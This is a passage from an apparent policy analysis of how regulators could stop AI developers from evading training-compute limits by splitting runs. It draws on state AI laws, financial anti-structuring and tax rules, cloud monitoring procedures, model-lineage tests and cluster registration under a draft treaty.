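The three state laws already combine a test for the model with a test for the company. *California SB 53* (2025) imposes some duties on any developer of a model above 10^26 operations, and heavier duties if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. According to the California State Assembly, legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition.

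New York and Illinois use the same revenue test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the revised act in March 2026. The revised act replaced the earlier test based on compute costs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois act also includes affiliates' revenue.

California's law counts affiliates toward revenue but not expressly toward compute. Suppose a parent company trains a model with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP by having three subsidiaries perform one stage each. Their combined revenue easily passes the revenue test, but each subsidiary uses only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its own compute helps decide whether it is a frontier developer. A court might disregard the split, but the text does not clearly require it to.

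The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* handles this case better because it defines a person to include a group of persons acting in concert. A regulator could therefore treat the three subsidiaries as one developer and add up their compute. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition, while SB 53 does not define "person".

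New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners every two years and after any major change. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent, and a publicly traded one only those with at least 50 percent. The earlier Illinois version has similar requirements but calls for yearly renewal. These lists help a regulator identify who owns a developer, but they do not include its subsidiaries, sister companies or contractors.

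Contractors are the hardest group for a budget to cover. An independent company that generates rollouts for a developer is not the developer's affiliate, and neither is a cloud company that rents it chips. The budget should assign each job to the organization that orders it, as the European guidelines do when they count work done on a provider's behalf. Otherwise a cloud company would exceed its budget just by serving customers, while a developer could stay within its budget by outsourcing. Counting a joint venture's compute toward the budgets of both developers would remove their incentive to use the venture as a third budget.

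## What anti-structuring rules in finance and tax law teach

Banks and tax offices have dealt with split transactions for decades, and several writers on AI have looked to them for guidance. Seferis and Fist think staged training most closely resembles cash structuring, since it changes the logistics while hardly changing the technical work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares identity checks on cloud customers to banks' duty to know who their customers are.

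Financial and tax laws counter splitting in four main ways. They add pieces together automatically, penalize or disregard splitting done for a forbidden purpose, treat commonly controlled companies as one, and let an official declare that separate parts belong together.

### Automatic addition

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Under the aggregation rule (31 CFR 1010.313), a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The rule applies whatever the customer's reason for making several transactions. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day.

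This rule applies only to transactions the bank knows about. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considered a customer who gave $7,000 to each of two agents of one money transmitter on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the transmitter knew about both, so the rule's wording requires it to add them up. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* rule for casinos more explicitly treats the casino as knowing whatever its employees learn in their work, including from examining the casino's books and logs.

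Tax treaties apply the same idea to time. Under the OECD's model treaty, a building site makes a foreign company taxable in a country only if it lasts more than 12 months. A builder could avoid the tax by giving one subsidiary a contract for the first eight months and another a contract for the next eight. A rule from the OECD's 2015 work on tax avoidance adds the two periods together if the companies are closely related, the work is connected and each period exceeds 30 days. Countries can opt out of the rule. The 30-day minimum spares companies from counting brief visits, but it also lets a builder avoid the rule by splitting the work into periods of 30 days or less.

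A compute version could read:

> All training that one developer carries out within 18 months on models that share a checkpoint counts together toward the limit. This includes the training of models used as teachers and the training that produced the checkpoint.

Under this rule, the three stages in the running example pass 10^25 FLOP during the second. The ten specialists and their base add up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, whether the developer merges or distills them. Nobody has to prove a purpose or wait until the models are combined. But the rule would also cover a company that turned one base model into ten unrelated products and never combined them. It would miss a student model if the developer had pretrained a separate base for it.

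A minimum size for each job, modeled on the 30 days, would be a mistake. If the rule ignored jobs below 10^22 FLOP, a developer could split the whole effort into jobs just under that size. The minimum should instead apply to the total compute of a developer's small jobs.

The cash rule's one-day period is much shorter, probably because banks handle so many transactions. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), lawmakers said that about 21.5 million cash reports were filed in 2025 and cited a finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports. Large training jobs are rare enough that a regulator could add them up over many months and read every report.

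### A purpose test

A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday triggers no report. Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making structuring a separate offense. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 U.S.C. 5324) forbids splitting transactions, or helping someone else split them, "for the purpose of evading" the report, even if the customer uses several banks. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender also breaks another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

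The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much an offender has to know in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff explained that they would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, but not a cashier's check. They provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks, where he bought checks for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him of structuring. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction 5–4, because the law then punished only "willful" violations and the jury had not had to decide whether Ratzlaf knew that structuring was illegal.

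The majority reasoned that people may split cash for innocent reasons. A shopkeeper might bring in $9,500 twice a week to make a tax audit less likely, and someone else might fear that bank reports would attract burglars. The Court also gave examples of legal splitting. An 1862 law taxed checks of $20 or more, and a debtor could avoid the tax by writing two checks for $10. Many people gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day to stay below the yearly limit for reporting gifts. If a rule set a compute budget for each calendar year, a developer could split training across two years in the same way.

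Congress removed the word "willfully" from the offense within nine months. In the meantime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions with the courts. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that a person knew about the bank's duty to report and split the transactions to avoid it. They do not have to show that the money came from a crime.

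The broad offense proved costly for lawful businesses. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, sampled cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized property in civil proceedings, mainly for structuring. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports the results for the 278 cases in which auditors could determine where the money came from:

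| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Legal source, with a tax violation | 21 |
| Legal source, with no other violation found | 231 |

The government kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases. Agents had relied mostly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owners only after seizing the money. In 54 cases the owners gave realistic explanations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that agents had considered the explanations. The audit shows that a suspicious pattern was poor evidence of the crimes the law was meant to expose, though it doesn't prove that all 231 owners were innocent. TIGTA noted that many of the patterns could indicate tax avoidance.

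Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reports that the head of IRS criminal investigations replied that the law does not distinguish between legal and illegal money. That was correct, but it was a flaw in the law, because people could lose money they had earned legally. The IRS had already stopped most seizures of legal money in October 2014. The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* reports that structuring's share of IRS seizures fell from over 25 percent in 2012 to half a percent in 2019, and that the agency returned more than $9.9 million to 174 owners. The institute campaigns against such seizures and represented some of the owners, but its figures come from the IRS's database.

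Congress made the change permanent in 2019. Under the U.S. Code's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments*, the IRS may seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if someone split it to hide another crime. The IRS must normally notify owners within 30 days, and owners can demand a prompt court hearing. The reform limits what the IRS may seize but does not narrow the offense.

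Intent also matters in tax law, but the consequences are milder. Under the step-transaction doctrine, which US judges developed over the twentieth century, a court can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the whole, but taking the steps separately does not lead to prison. Courts have used three tests for combining steps, and meeting one is generally enough.

| Test | Question | Three training stages | Ten merged specialists |
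|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Did the first step come with an obligation to take the later ones? | Met if the developer had signed for all 100 days of chips | Rarely met, since a developer needs no contract to merge its own models |
| End result | Did the parties intend the final result from the start? | Met if one plan covers all 20 trillion tokens | Met if the plan includes the merged model |
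| Mutual interdependence | Would the early steps have been pointless without the later ones? | Doubtful, since each stage can end with a usable model | Doubtful if each specialist is useful alone |

The end-result test fits compute best, and the training files can supply evidence for applying it. A learning-rate schedule calculated for 20 trillion tokens suggests that the developer planned all three stages together. So does a first stage that ended without the annealing a finished model normally needs. Routers trained to work together would suggest that the developer planned the specialists together.

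A purpose test for compute might say:

> Nobody may divide training, or help someone else divide it, if one of the main purposes is to avoid a duty or ban that would apply to the work as a whole.

"One of the main purposes" is easier to prove than "the purpose", and many tax treaties now use a similar phrase. The developer in the running example would break this rule if its managers chose three stages because of the limit, but not if the same three jobs resulted from renting chips available only in 33-day blocks. The specialists are a harder case, because separate teams do work faster on separate models, and a prosecutor would need documents or witnesses to show that the limit was also a reason.

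Requiring proof that the defendant knew splitting was illegal, as in *Ratzlaf*, would seldom protect a large company with a legal department, but it might protect a volunteer who lends chips to a training run over the internet and has never heard of a compute limit. Under the words "help someone else", a cloud salesperson who advised a customer on splitting a training run could become a codefendant, as the casino employee who accompanied Ratzlaf did.

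The record of the law against structuring cash transactions suggests that a similar offense for AI training should have a limited role. Authorities should ask a developer about a series of jobs just under a limit before imposing any penalty. If the developer split its work only to avoid a notification, the ordinary remedy could be to treat the jobs as one, require the notification and impose a fine. Deleting the model or confiscating chips would be more appropriate if the splitting concealed a banned training run.

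### Common control

FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) explains when banks should add together the transactions of companies with the same owner. A bank presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, but may conclude otherwise if, for example, they share staff and an address, or if one company repeatedly pays another's bills from its account. In FinCEN's example, two companies have the same owner and address and repeatedly mix their funds. When employees deposit $6,000 for one company and $5,000 for the other on the same day, the bank has to report $11,000.

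Other US laws combine companies based mainly on ownership. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires employers with at least 50 full-time workers to offer health insurance or risk a penalty, and it counts companies under common control as one employer. For a parent company and its subsidiary, common control generally means at least 80 percent ownership. Until 2018, companies paid lower tax rates on small profits, and a similar rule made related companies share one set of those lower rates. A fixed ownership threshold is easy to apply but also easy to avoid, since a parent can sell just over 20 percent of a subsidiary and still run it.

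A second OECD rule also considers what the companies do. A foreign company's warehouse or purchasing office usually does not make it taxable in a country if the work there is only preparatory or auxiliary. A business could try to keep this exemption by dividing its work among several such offices under different subsidiaries. The rule against fragmented activities removes the exemption if closely related companies perform complementary functions of one cohesive business and their combined work is more than preparatory or auxiliary. Unlike the rule on building contracts, it can combine activities at different places, but only within the same country.

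These ideas suggest a definition of a developer:

> Companies under common control should count as one developer. So should companies that do not train independently, for example because they share researchers, pay each other's computing bills or perform complementary parts of one training effort.

The definition decides whose jobs belong together, so it makes no difference when one company runs all three stages or trains all ten specialists. It matters when three subsidiaries each run one stage, because the automatic rule above can then add their compute together. It also covers a group in which some subsidiaries train specialists and another distills them into a student. Three unrelated companies that each train the same published model would remain separate unless they shared staff or money or had agreed on the work in advance.

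An AI regulator could reverse FinCEN's presumption by counting commonly owned AI developers together unless they show that they train independently. This seems reasonable because few companies can run large training jobs, whereas banks serve too many small companies to investigate them all.

### An official's power to treat parts as one

British businesses must register for value-added tax (VAT) if their taxable sales over 12 months exceed a threshold, which rose to £90,000 in April 2024. Owners sometimes try to stay below it by splitting a business, for example by running a pub's bar as one business and its kitchen as another. The tax authority, HMRC, can then direct that the parts count as a single business. It considers how closely the parts are linked financially, economically and organizationally. Since 1997 it has not had to prove that the owners split the business to avoid tax. A direction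 applies only to the future, and the owners can appeal.

The US Treasury can also counter evasion of cash reports by ordering businesses in a particular area to report smaller transactions. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes one such order, which requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. A compute regulator that noticed many jobs just below 10^25 FLOP could likewise require, for six months, that some cloud companies report jobs above 10^24 FLOP.

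The British power could translate into a rule like this:

> If separate training efforts have close financial, technical or organizational links and would together exceed the limit, the regulator may direct that they count as one. Past compute counts toward the total, but new duties begin on the date of the direction. The developers may appeal.

Counting past compute is the main change from the British rule. If a direction covered only future training, the developer in the running example could finish two stages, receive the direction and still complete the third stage below the limit. Even with this change, the power is slow, because an investigation could easily take longer than a stage, which lasts about 33 days.

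The power is more useful in the case of the ten specialists. A regulator could issue a direction after they had been merged or distilled, and the developer would then have to evaluate and report on a model that was still in use. This would close the gap in the European guidelines without adding every teacher model to every count. A direction could also cover three formally unrelated companies if there was evidence of close links between them. Under a ban, however, a direction would come too late to prevent the training and could only restrict what happened to the model afterward.

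Developers would dislike not knowing in advance how a regulator might group their training jobs. Tax authorities often reduce similar uncertainty by giving binding answers about planned transactions, and an AI regulator could do the same. Before renting any chips, a developer planning ten specialist models could describe its plans and learn whether the regulator would count the models together.

### Where the analogy fails

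Two deposits of $9,000 make exactly $18,000, however long the customer waits between them. FLOP also add up exactly, but the capability they produce may not. If the merged model in the example is only as good as its best specialist, it matches a model trained in a single run of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 40 percent of the compute used. An automatic rule may therefore cover a model that is weaker than its total compute suggests.

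Banks are also independent of their customers, so they record every deposit and have no stake in hiding it. A developer may train on its own machines, where no outside company keeps a record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud companies' billing records leave out such machines. The paper also found in April 2026 that regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on figures that developers reported themselves. Rules modelled on bank reporting would therefore miss much of the relevant computing unless developers had to keep and disclose their own records. Even a cloud company that sees a job may not know its purpose, whereas a bank can count cash without knowing what the customer will buy.

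Deposit patterns often misled investigators, and patterns in training jobs are likely to be even weaker evidence of intent. Developers have more lawful reasons than depositors to divide their work, including the power shortages that Kryś and colleagues describe. This is a reason to rely mainly on automatic addition, which requires no accusation, and to keep the purpose test for false declarations, sham companies and arrangements that the drafters of the counting rules did not foresee.

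Both kinds of limit go out of date, but compute limits do so much faster. The $10,000 limit has never been adjusted for inflation, so it covers ever smaller transactions in real terms. Members of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in June that a proposed rule had again left it unchanged. In September, the Treasury was considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would triple the limit to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold each year, it will increase about a thousandfold in five years, so a compute limit needs much more frequent review.

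## Recognizing that separate jobs belong to one model

Training jobs have no identifier that shows which model they contribute to, so an aggregation rule works only if someone can establish which jobs belong to the same model. The evidence can come from what a cloud company measures while a job runs, from the developer's records, or from the model's weights.

### The procedure of Seferis and Fist

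Seferis and Fist designed a procedure for cloud companies and a regulator to run together. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, running time, energy use and data traffic without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central regulator, if necessary under identification numbers instead of names.
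- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Cloud companies already collect most of these measurements for billing and maintenance. But according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the companies cannot currently verify finer details, such as which data a job trained on, without access to the customer's code and data. Shared reporting is only partly in place. Seferis and Fist consider this a political problem because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common system.

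The procedure sorts individual jobs and then adds them up:

1. If the customer declares a job as training, it counts as training.
2. For any other job, the cloud company compares three measurements with set thresholds: total FLOP, speed in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training. A job that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is cleared.
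3. For each customer, the regulator collects the jobs that were not cleared and adds up those that ran one after another.
4. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. It repeats the addition for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.
6. If any total reaches the legal compute limit, or any combined speed reaches the speed threshold, the regulator inspects the customer.

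In step 2, the threshold for total FLOP has to be well below the legal limit, because many small jobs can add up to a large one. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24.

They argue that disguising a job doesn't help, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs. This is true of the whole effort, but splitting lowers the figures for each job, so the procedure depends on steps 3 to 5 to recombine them.

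The rule for sequential jobs is deliberately crude. It adds up all of a customer's successive jobs that might be training, whether or not they contribute to the same model. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the three stages in the running example would trigger an inspection, but so would training a long series of small, unrelated models. A busy chatbot would also count as possible training because its total compute is high. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because so few customers can afford frontier training.

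The procedure has a gap that a regulator could easily close. It covers only jobs that are running or that a customer has submitted for the future, so a developer who submitted the second stage after the first had finished would not have both on the list at once. The regulator should therefore keep finished jobs on the list for at least the 18 months that a developer might take. Because the procedure starts from a single customer's identity, the regulator would also need to group related customers, for example with the common-control definition suggested earlier.

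Seferis and Fist argue for the procedure but do not test it. They note that the public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training, so nobody knows how many false alarms the procedure would produce.

### The speed test

The speed threshold is the strongest part of the procedure, because it doesn't require anyone to link jobs. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stays below it needs three to four years to reach the legal limit. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a period of three years, or 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, the threshold is

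10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

An H100 at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so this equals roughly 2,700 chips. The table repeats the calculation for lower limits. The last column is for a regulator who cannot measure utilization and so must assume the full rated speed.

| Compute limit (FLOP) | Speed threshold (FLOP per second) | H100s at 40 percent | H100s at full speed |
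|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1.06 × 10^18 | 2,700 | 1,070 |
| 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^17 | 270 | 110 |
| 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^16 | 27 | 11 |

The running example uses 7,000 H100s, which together run at 26 times the speed allowed under a limit of 10^25 FLOP. The developer would therefore trigger an inspection on the first day of the first stage, long before the total passed the limit. Dividing the effort into 2,400 one-hour jobs would not prevent this, since each job would run just as fast. Dividing it among three sites would not prevent it either, because each site would have 2,300 chips, more than eight times the threshold.

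The test is much less practical at 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban a training run. Twenty-seven H100s fit into four ordinary servers, which far more than ten companies can host. Many of the users would be universities and small firms with no interest in frontier models. At the same utilization, the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster is stricter still.

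The speed test also has a weakness at 10^25 FLOP, because it applies only to a single job, a sequence of jobs or a group of jobs that exchange data. The ten specialists described earlier need 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP each. If each trained on 260 chips, all ten could finish in about six months without any job reaching the speed threshold. The procedure would not add them together because they exchange no data while they train. The shared base would still trigger an inspection unless the developer had started from another company's published model.

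Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their procedure fails in one case, this kind of independent training. A regulator could cover this case by adding up all of a customer's possible training jobs, as an organization-wide budget does, but that would produce more false alarms.

### The dispute over data traffic

If the sites training one model each run slowly enough to pass the speed test, their exchanges of updates may be the only sign visible from outside that the jobs belong together. In the running example, a developer willing to wait 18 months would need at least five such jobs.

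Seferis and Fist expect data exchanges between the jobs to stand out. A training job rarely needs to send data outside its cluster, so they would treat any apparent training job that does as suspicious. DiLoCo and similar methods reduce the traffic about 500-fold, but for a frontier model even a thousandth of the usual amount is a lot of data. The exchanges also occur at regular intervals, which creates a recognizable pattern.

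Robi Rahman reaches the opposite conclusion in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rating monitoring internet traffic "very low" in effectiveness against both companies and states. Rahman estimates that sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents can together exceed 10^25 FLOP while each uses less than 40 megabits per second. The average American connection can upload at 57. Because nearly all traffic is encrypted, an observer sees only how much data moves and where it goes, and the developer can vary both without slowing the training.

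With the methods of Covenant-72B, the three sites in the running example would generate little traffic. An update for 200 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at full precision, or about 5.5 gigabytes after 146-fold compression. If each site sent one update every 20 minutes, it would average 37 megabits per second, or about 40 terabytes over 100 days. Nobody has shown that such strong compression works for a model of this size.

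Seferis and Fist would set the traffic threshold by multiplying the size of the model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. With 400 gigabytes per exchange (the weights at 16 bits) and a million updates, the product is 400,000 terabytes. Lowering it a thousandfold gives 400 terabytes, ten times as much as each site would send. A threshold low enough to catch the sites would be close to the volume of ordinary transfers, such as loading a third of the training text, which would take about 27 terabytes at four bytes per token.

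Most of the disagreement comes from assuming different settings. Seferis and Fist assume that the developer rents chips from a few cloud companies that verify customers and report to a regulator. Such a company knows that a job occupies hundreds of AI chips and can compare its traffic with that of other jobs on similar hardware, so it may have reason to ask about a steady 37 megabits per second. Rahman assumes undeclared private sites. An internet provider would have to pick them out from millions of homes and offices with similar traffic, without knowing what equipment each building contains.

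Compression has also weakened the argument for cloud companies, so the settings don't explain everything. Sites can also pass updates through ordinary cloud storage instead of contacting each other directly, as Cursor did for Composer 2. A test for data that two jobs exchange "with each other" would miss this unless it included shared storage. Decoupled DiLoCo lets sites send updates whenever they are ready, so the timing can be irregular too.

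Kryś and colleagues think a cloud company might detect parallel jobs from the volume of data and the internet addresses involved, but that this will be difficult unless companies share information. They also think developers could probably hide the pattern. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make each exchange last longer. Kryś and colleagues find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

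Reducing the traffic makes training more expensive. Rahman estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP with small sites would cost $31 million with connections of 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 megabits per second, and $2.8 billion at 10. A regulator can't exploit this directly, because limiting everyone to 10 megabits per second would be politically impossible. But the expense means that some traffic will remain, and in a cloud with good reporting, that traffic can justify a closer look at a customer. It would be weak evidence for a penalty and of little use for finding private sites.

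### Checkpoint records and partial re-runs

Once a regulator has a reason to inspect, it needs to know which checkpoint each job started from. The simplest evidence is a signed record for every job, listing the models it loaded, the data and compute it used, and the checkpoint it produced. The record can identify a checkpoint by its hash, a short code calculated from the file, so neither the regulator nor the cloud company needs to see the weights. Any change to the file changes the hash. If one job's final hash matches another's starting hash, the two jobs belong to the same model lineage, and the regulator can add up their compute. The record for a merged model would list several starting hashes.

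Voluntary records are often incomplete. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60 percent of models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models, have no documented parent. A dishonest developer could also claim that a job started from random weights, or alter a checkpoint slightly so that its hash no longer matched.

An inspector can check such claims by repeating part of the training. The inspector loads a recorded checkpoint, trains it on the recorded text and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint, allowing for small rounding differences. To test a claim that a job started from random weights, the inspector repeats the beginning of the job.

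Random sampling can also expose false entries elsewhere in the record. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats n of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a stage of 8 × 10^24 FLOP has 1,000 segments and the inspector reruns 50 of them. If a tenth of the segments are false, the inspector has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one. If only a hundredth are false, the chance is 39 percent. Either way, the check takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer has to keep about 2.4 petabytes of checkpoints with their optimizer states.

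*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes partial re-runs as one part of a system for checking whether rival states comply with an agreement. Inspectors would need separate computers that both sides trust, because a re-run exposes the model and its data. Researchers still need tests that can detect code and data designed to pass a re-run while concealing something else.

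A correct record can still leave out a whole job. To detect omitted jobs, Baker and colleagues propose measuring a data center's power use and checking whether the declared jobs account for all of its computing. Devices could also intercept data passing between chips so that it can be compared with the declared work. They expect that developers can evade these technical checks until research makes substantial progress. Their proposals also cover only operations with thousands of chips running for months, which excludes many of the small sites in Rahman's scenario.

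### Tests of shared ancestry

If the records are missing or unreliable, an investigator can check the models themselves for signs of common ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, which can be reordered along with their connections without changing the model's answers. If two models started from different random weights, similar units should therefore occupy the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how often the paired units are in the same position. It then gives a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated.

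Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had trained on 750 billion further tokens, 37.5 percent of the original training budget. It also gave no false positive for two models trained on the same data from different random initial weights.

A developer could defeat this test by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of weights. They believe a developer could only shuffle both sets in the same way, so the two matchings should agree if the models are related. The second test gives no exact p-value, but it separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also compare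 models with different architectures and locate the parts they share, so it might recognize copied layers in a model assembled from experts.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, always from the same positions. It named the correct parent for all 13 models in the main test and produced no false match in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. If y stands for the sampled weights of the merged model and x_i for those of each possible parent, it finds the shares α_i for which

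y ≈ Σ α_i · x_i, with Σ α_i = 1

For one merged model with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it needs a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list leads to misleading shares. It also found no match for a model that its developer had expanded from 32 to 48 layers, so expansion can hide a model's parent. The samples are small, and the researchers warn that a determined developer can defeat the method. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes another fingerprint based on weights and also reports that existing approaches can fail in many lineage comparisons.

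A regulator may have no access to the suspected model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the original developer's training transcript, which is the training text in the order the developer used it. Models memorize recent text slightly better than older text. The researchers measure the probability that the suspected model assigns to passages from the transcript, and check whether later passages tend to score higher. Since the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model should show no such trend.

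The trend is faint but becomes clear over many passages. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was around 10^−8 or lower in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had seriously damaged the model. The test still worked on a model that had trained on 2.3 trillion further tokens, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries. It also exposed an error in the public training record of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model that had apparently trained on a different version of the dataset from the one in its documentation.

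Developers may not want to disclose their training text. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the transcript, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A regulator could require developers to deposit a partial transcript before training begins.

Tests based only on a model's answers are less suited to proving ancestry. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, collected four answers to each of 20 prompts and tried to identify which of 115 known checkpoints had written them. Choosing the closest match was right 81 percent of the time, and a trained classifier was right 90 percent of the time. This method could reveal that a company is offering customers a different model from the one it declared, but it can only choose among checkpoints already on file. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more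 alike than a model and its own descendant, so similar answers do not prove a common origin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for this by using the similarity of unrelated models with the same specialty as a baseline.

| Test | Access needed | Further training | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Detected after 750 billion tokens | Can locate shared parts | Treats the student as unrelated to its teacher |
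| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | Detected in models with continued pretraining | Estimates shares from a list of possible parents | Not detectable |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Training transcript and queries | Detected after 2.3 trillion tokens | Detected in averages of fine-tuned copies | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Queries and a file of known models | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

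Merged models are also harder to trace with other methods. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) used models' internal representations of refusals to assign all 76 test models to the right one of six families, but the margin was smallest for merged models.

None of these tests measures how much computing was used to turn one model into another. A regulator who proves that one checkpoint descends from another still needs the job records to calculate the total training compute. The tests are most useful for showing that a record is false, for example when a company claims to have trained a model from scratch.

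Distilled specialists remain the most difficult case. If the student and its ten teachers all started from one base, comparing their weights should show that they are related, but so would comparing ten separate products built on that base. To prove that the specialists taught the student, the regulator needs the student's training record. In on-policy distillation, the training job queries the teachers while it runs, so a complete record would list all ten. If the developer saved the teachers' answers beforehand and trained on those, the record would also have to identify the models that generated them.

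## Registering small clusters and tracking chips

Job records, traffic data and re-runs help only with computing that a cloud company or an inspector already knows about. If a developer trains on undeclared machines, a regulator cannot count that computing toward the total. A second defense is for governments to register clusters and track chips, so that too few unregistered chips remain for a large undeclared effort.

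### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together over any network. Each government would have 120 days to register its clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

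The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but smaller clusters are harder to find. A single site with 16 H100s needs about two years to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would exceed the limit by accident. Scher and colleagues think the limit might still have to fall to eight.

The timetable in the treaty's own appendix shows how hard small clusters are to find. Authorities would be expected to locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The treaty text allows 120 days for clusters of 16 to 100, but the appendix estimates up to two years, by which time a hidden two-year training run could be nearly finished.

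### The memory amendment

The original limit counted only speed, which left a gap for chips with a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are together slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) instead of 1,280. A site with those fifty A100s could train the 200-billion-parameter model in the running example without registering. Sixteen H100s have too little memory for that, which is one reason training at small sites wastes compute.

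In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman proposes that clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory should also have to register. The largest unregistered A100 cluster would shrink from 50 chips to 16, which together are only as fast as five H100s, and the largest model that fits into an unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and that reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $46 million instead of $31 million, about 50 percent more.

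MIRI has adopted the change, which it announced in April in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The current draft by Scher and colleagues includes it. The announcement put the increase in cost higher, at nearly double. But MIRI's *Article II*, the version of the treaty's definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still counted only speed in June 2026.

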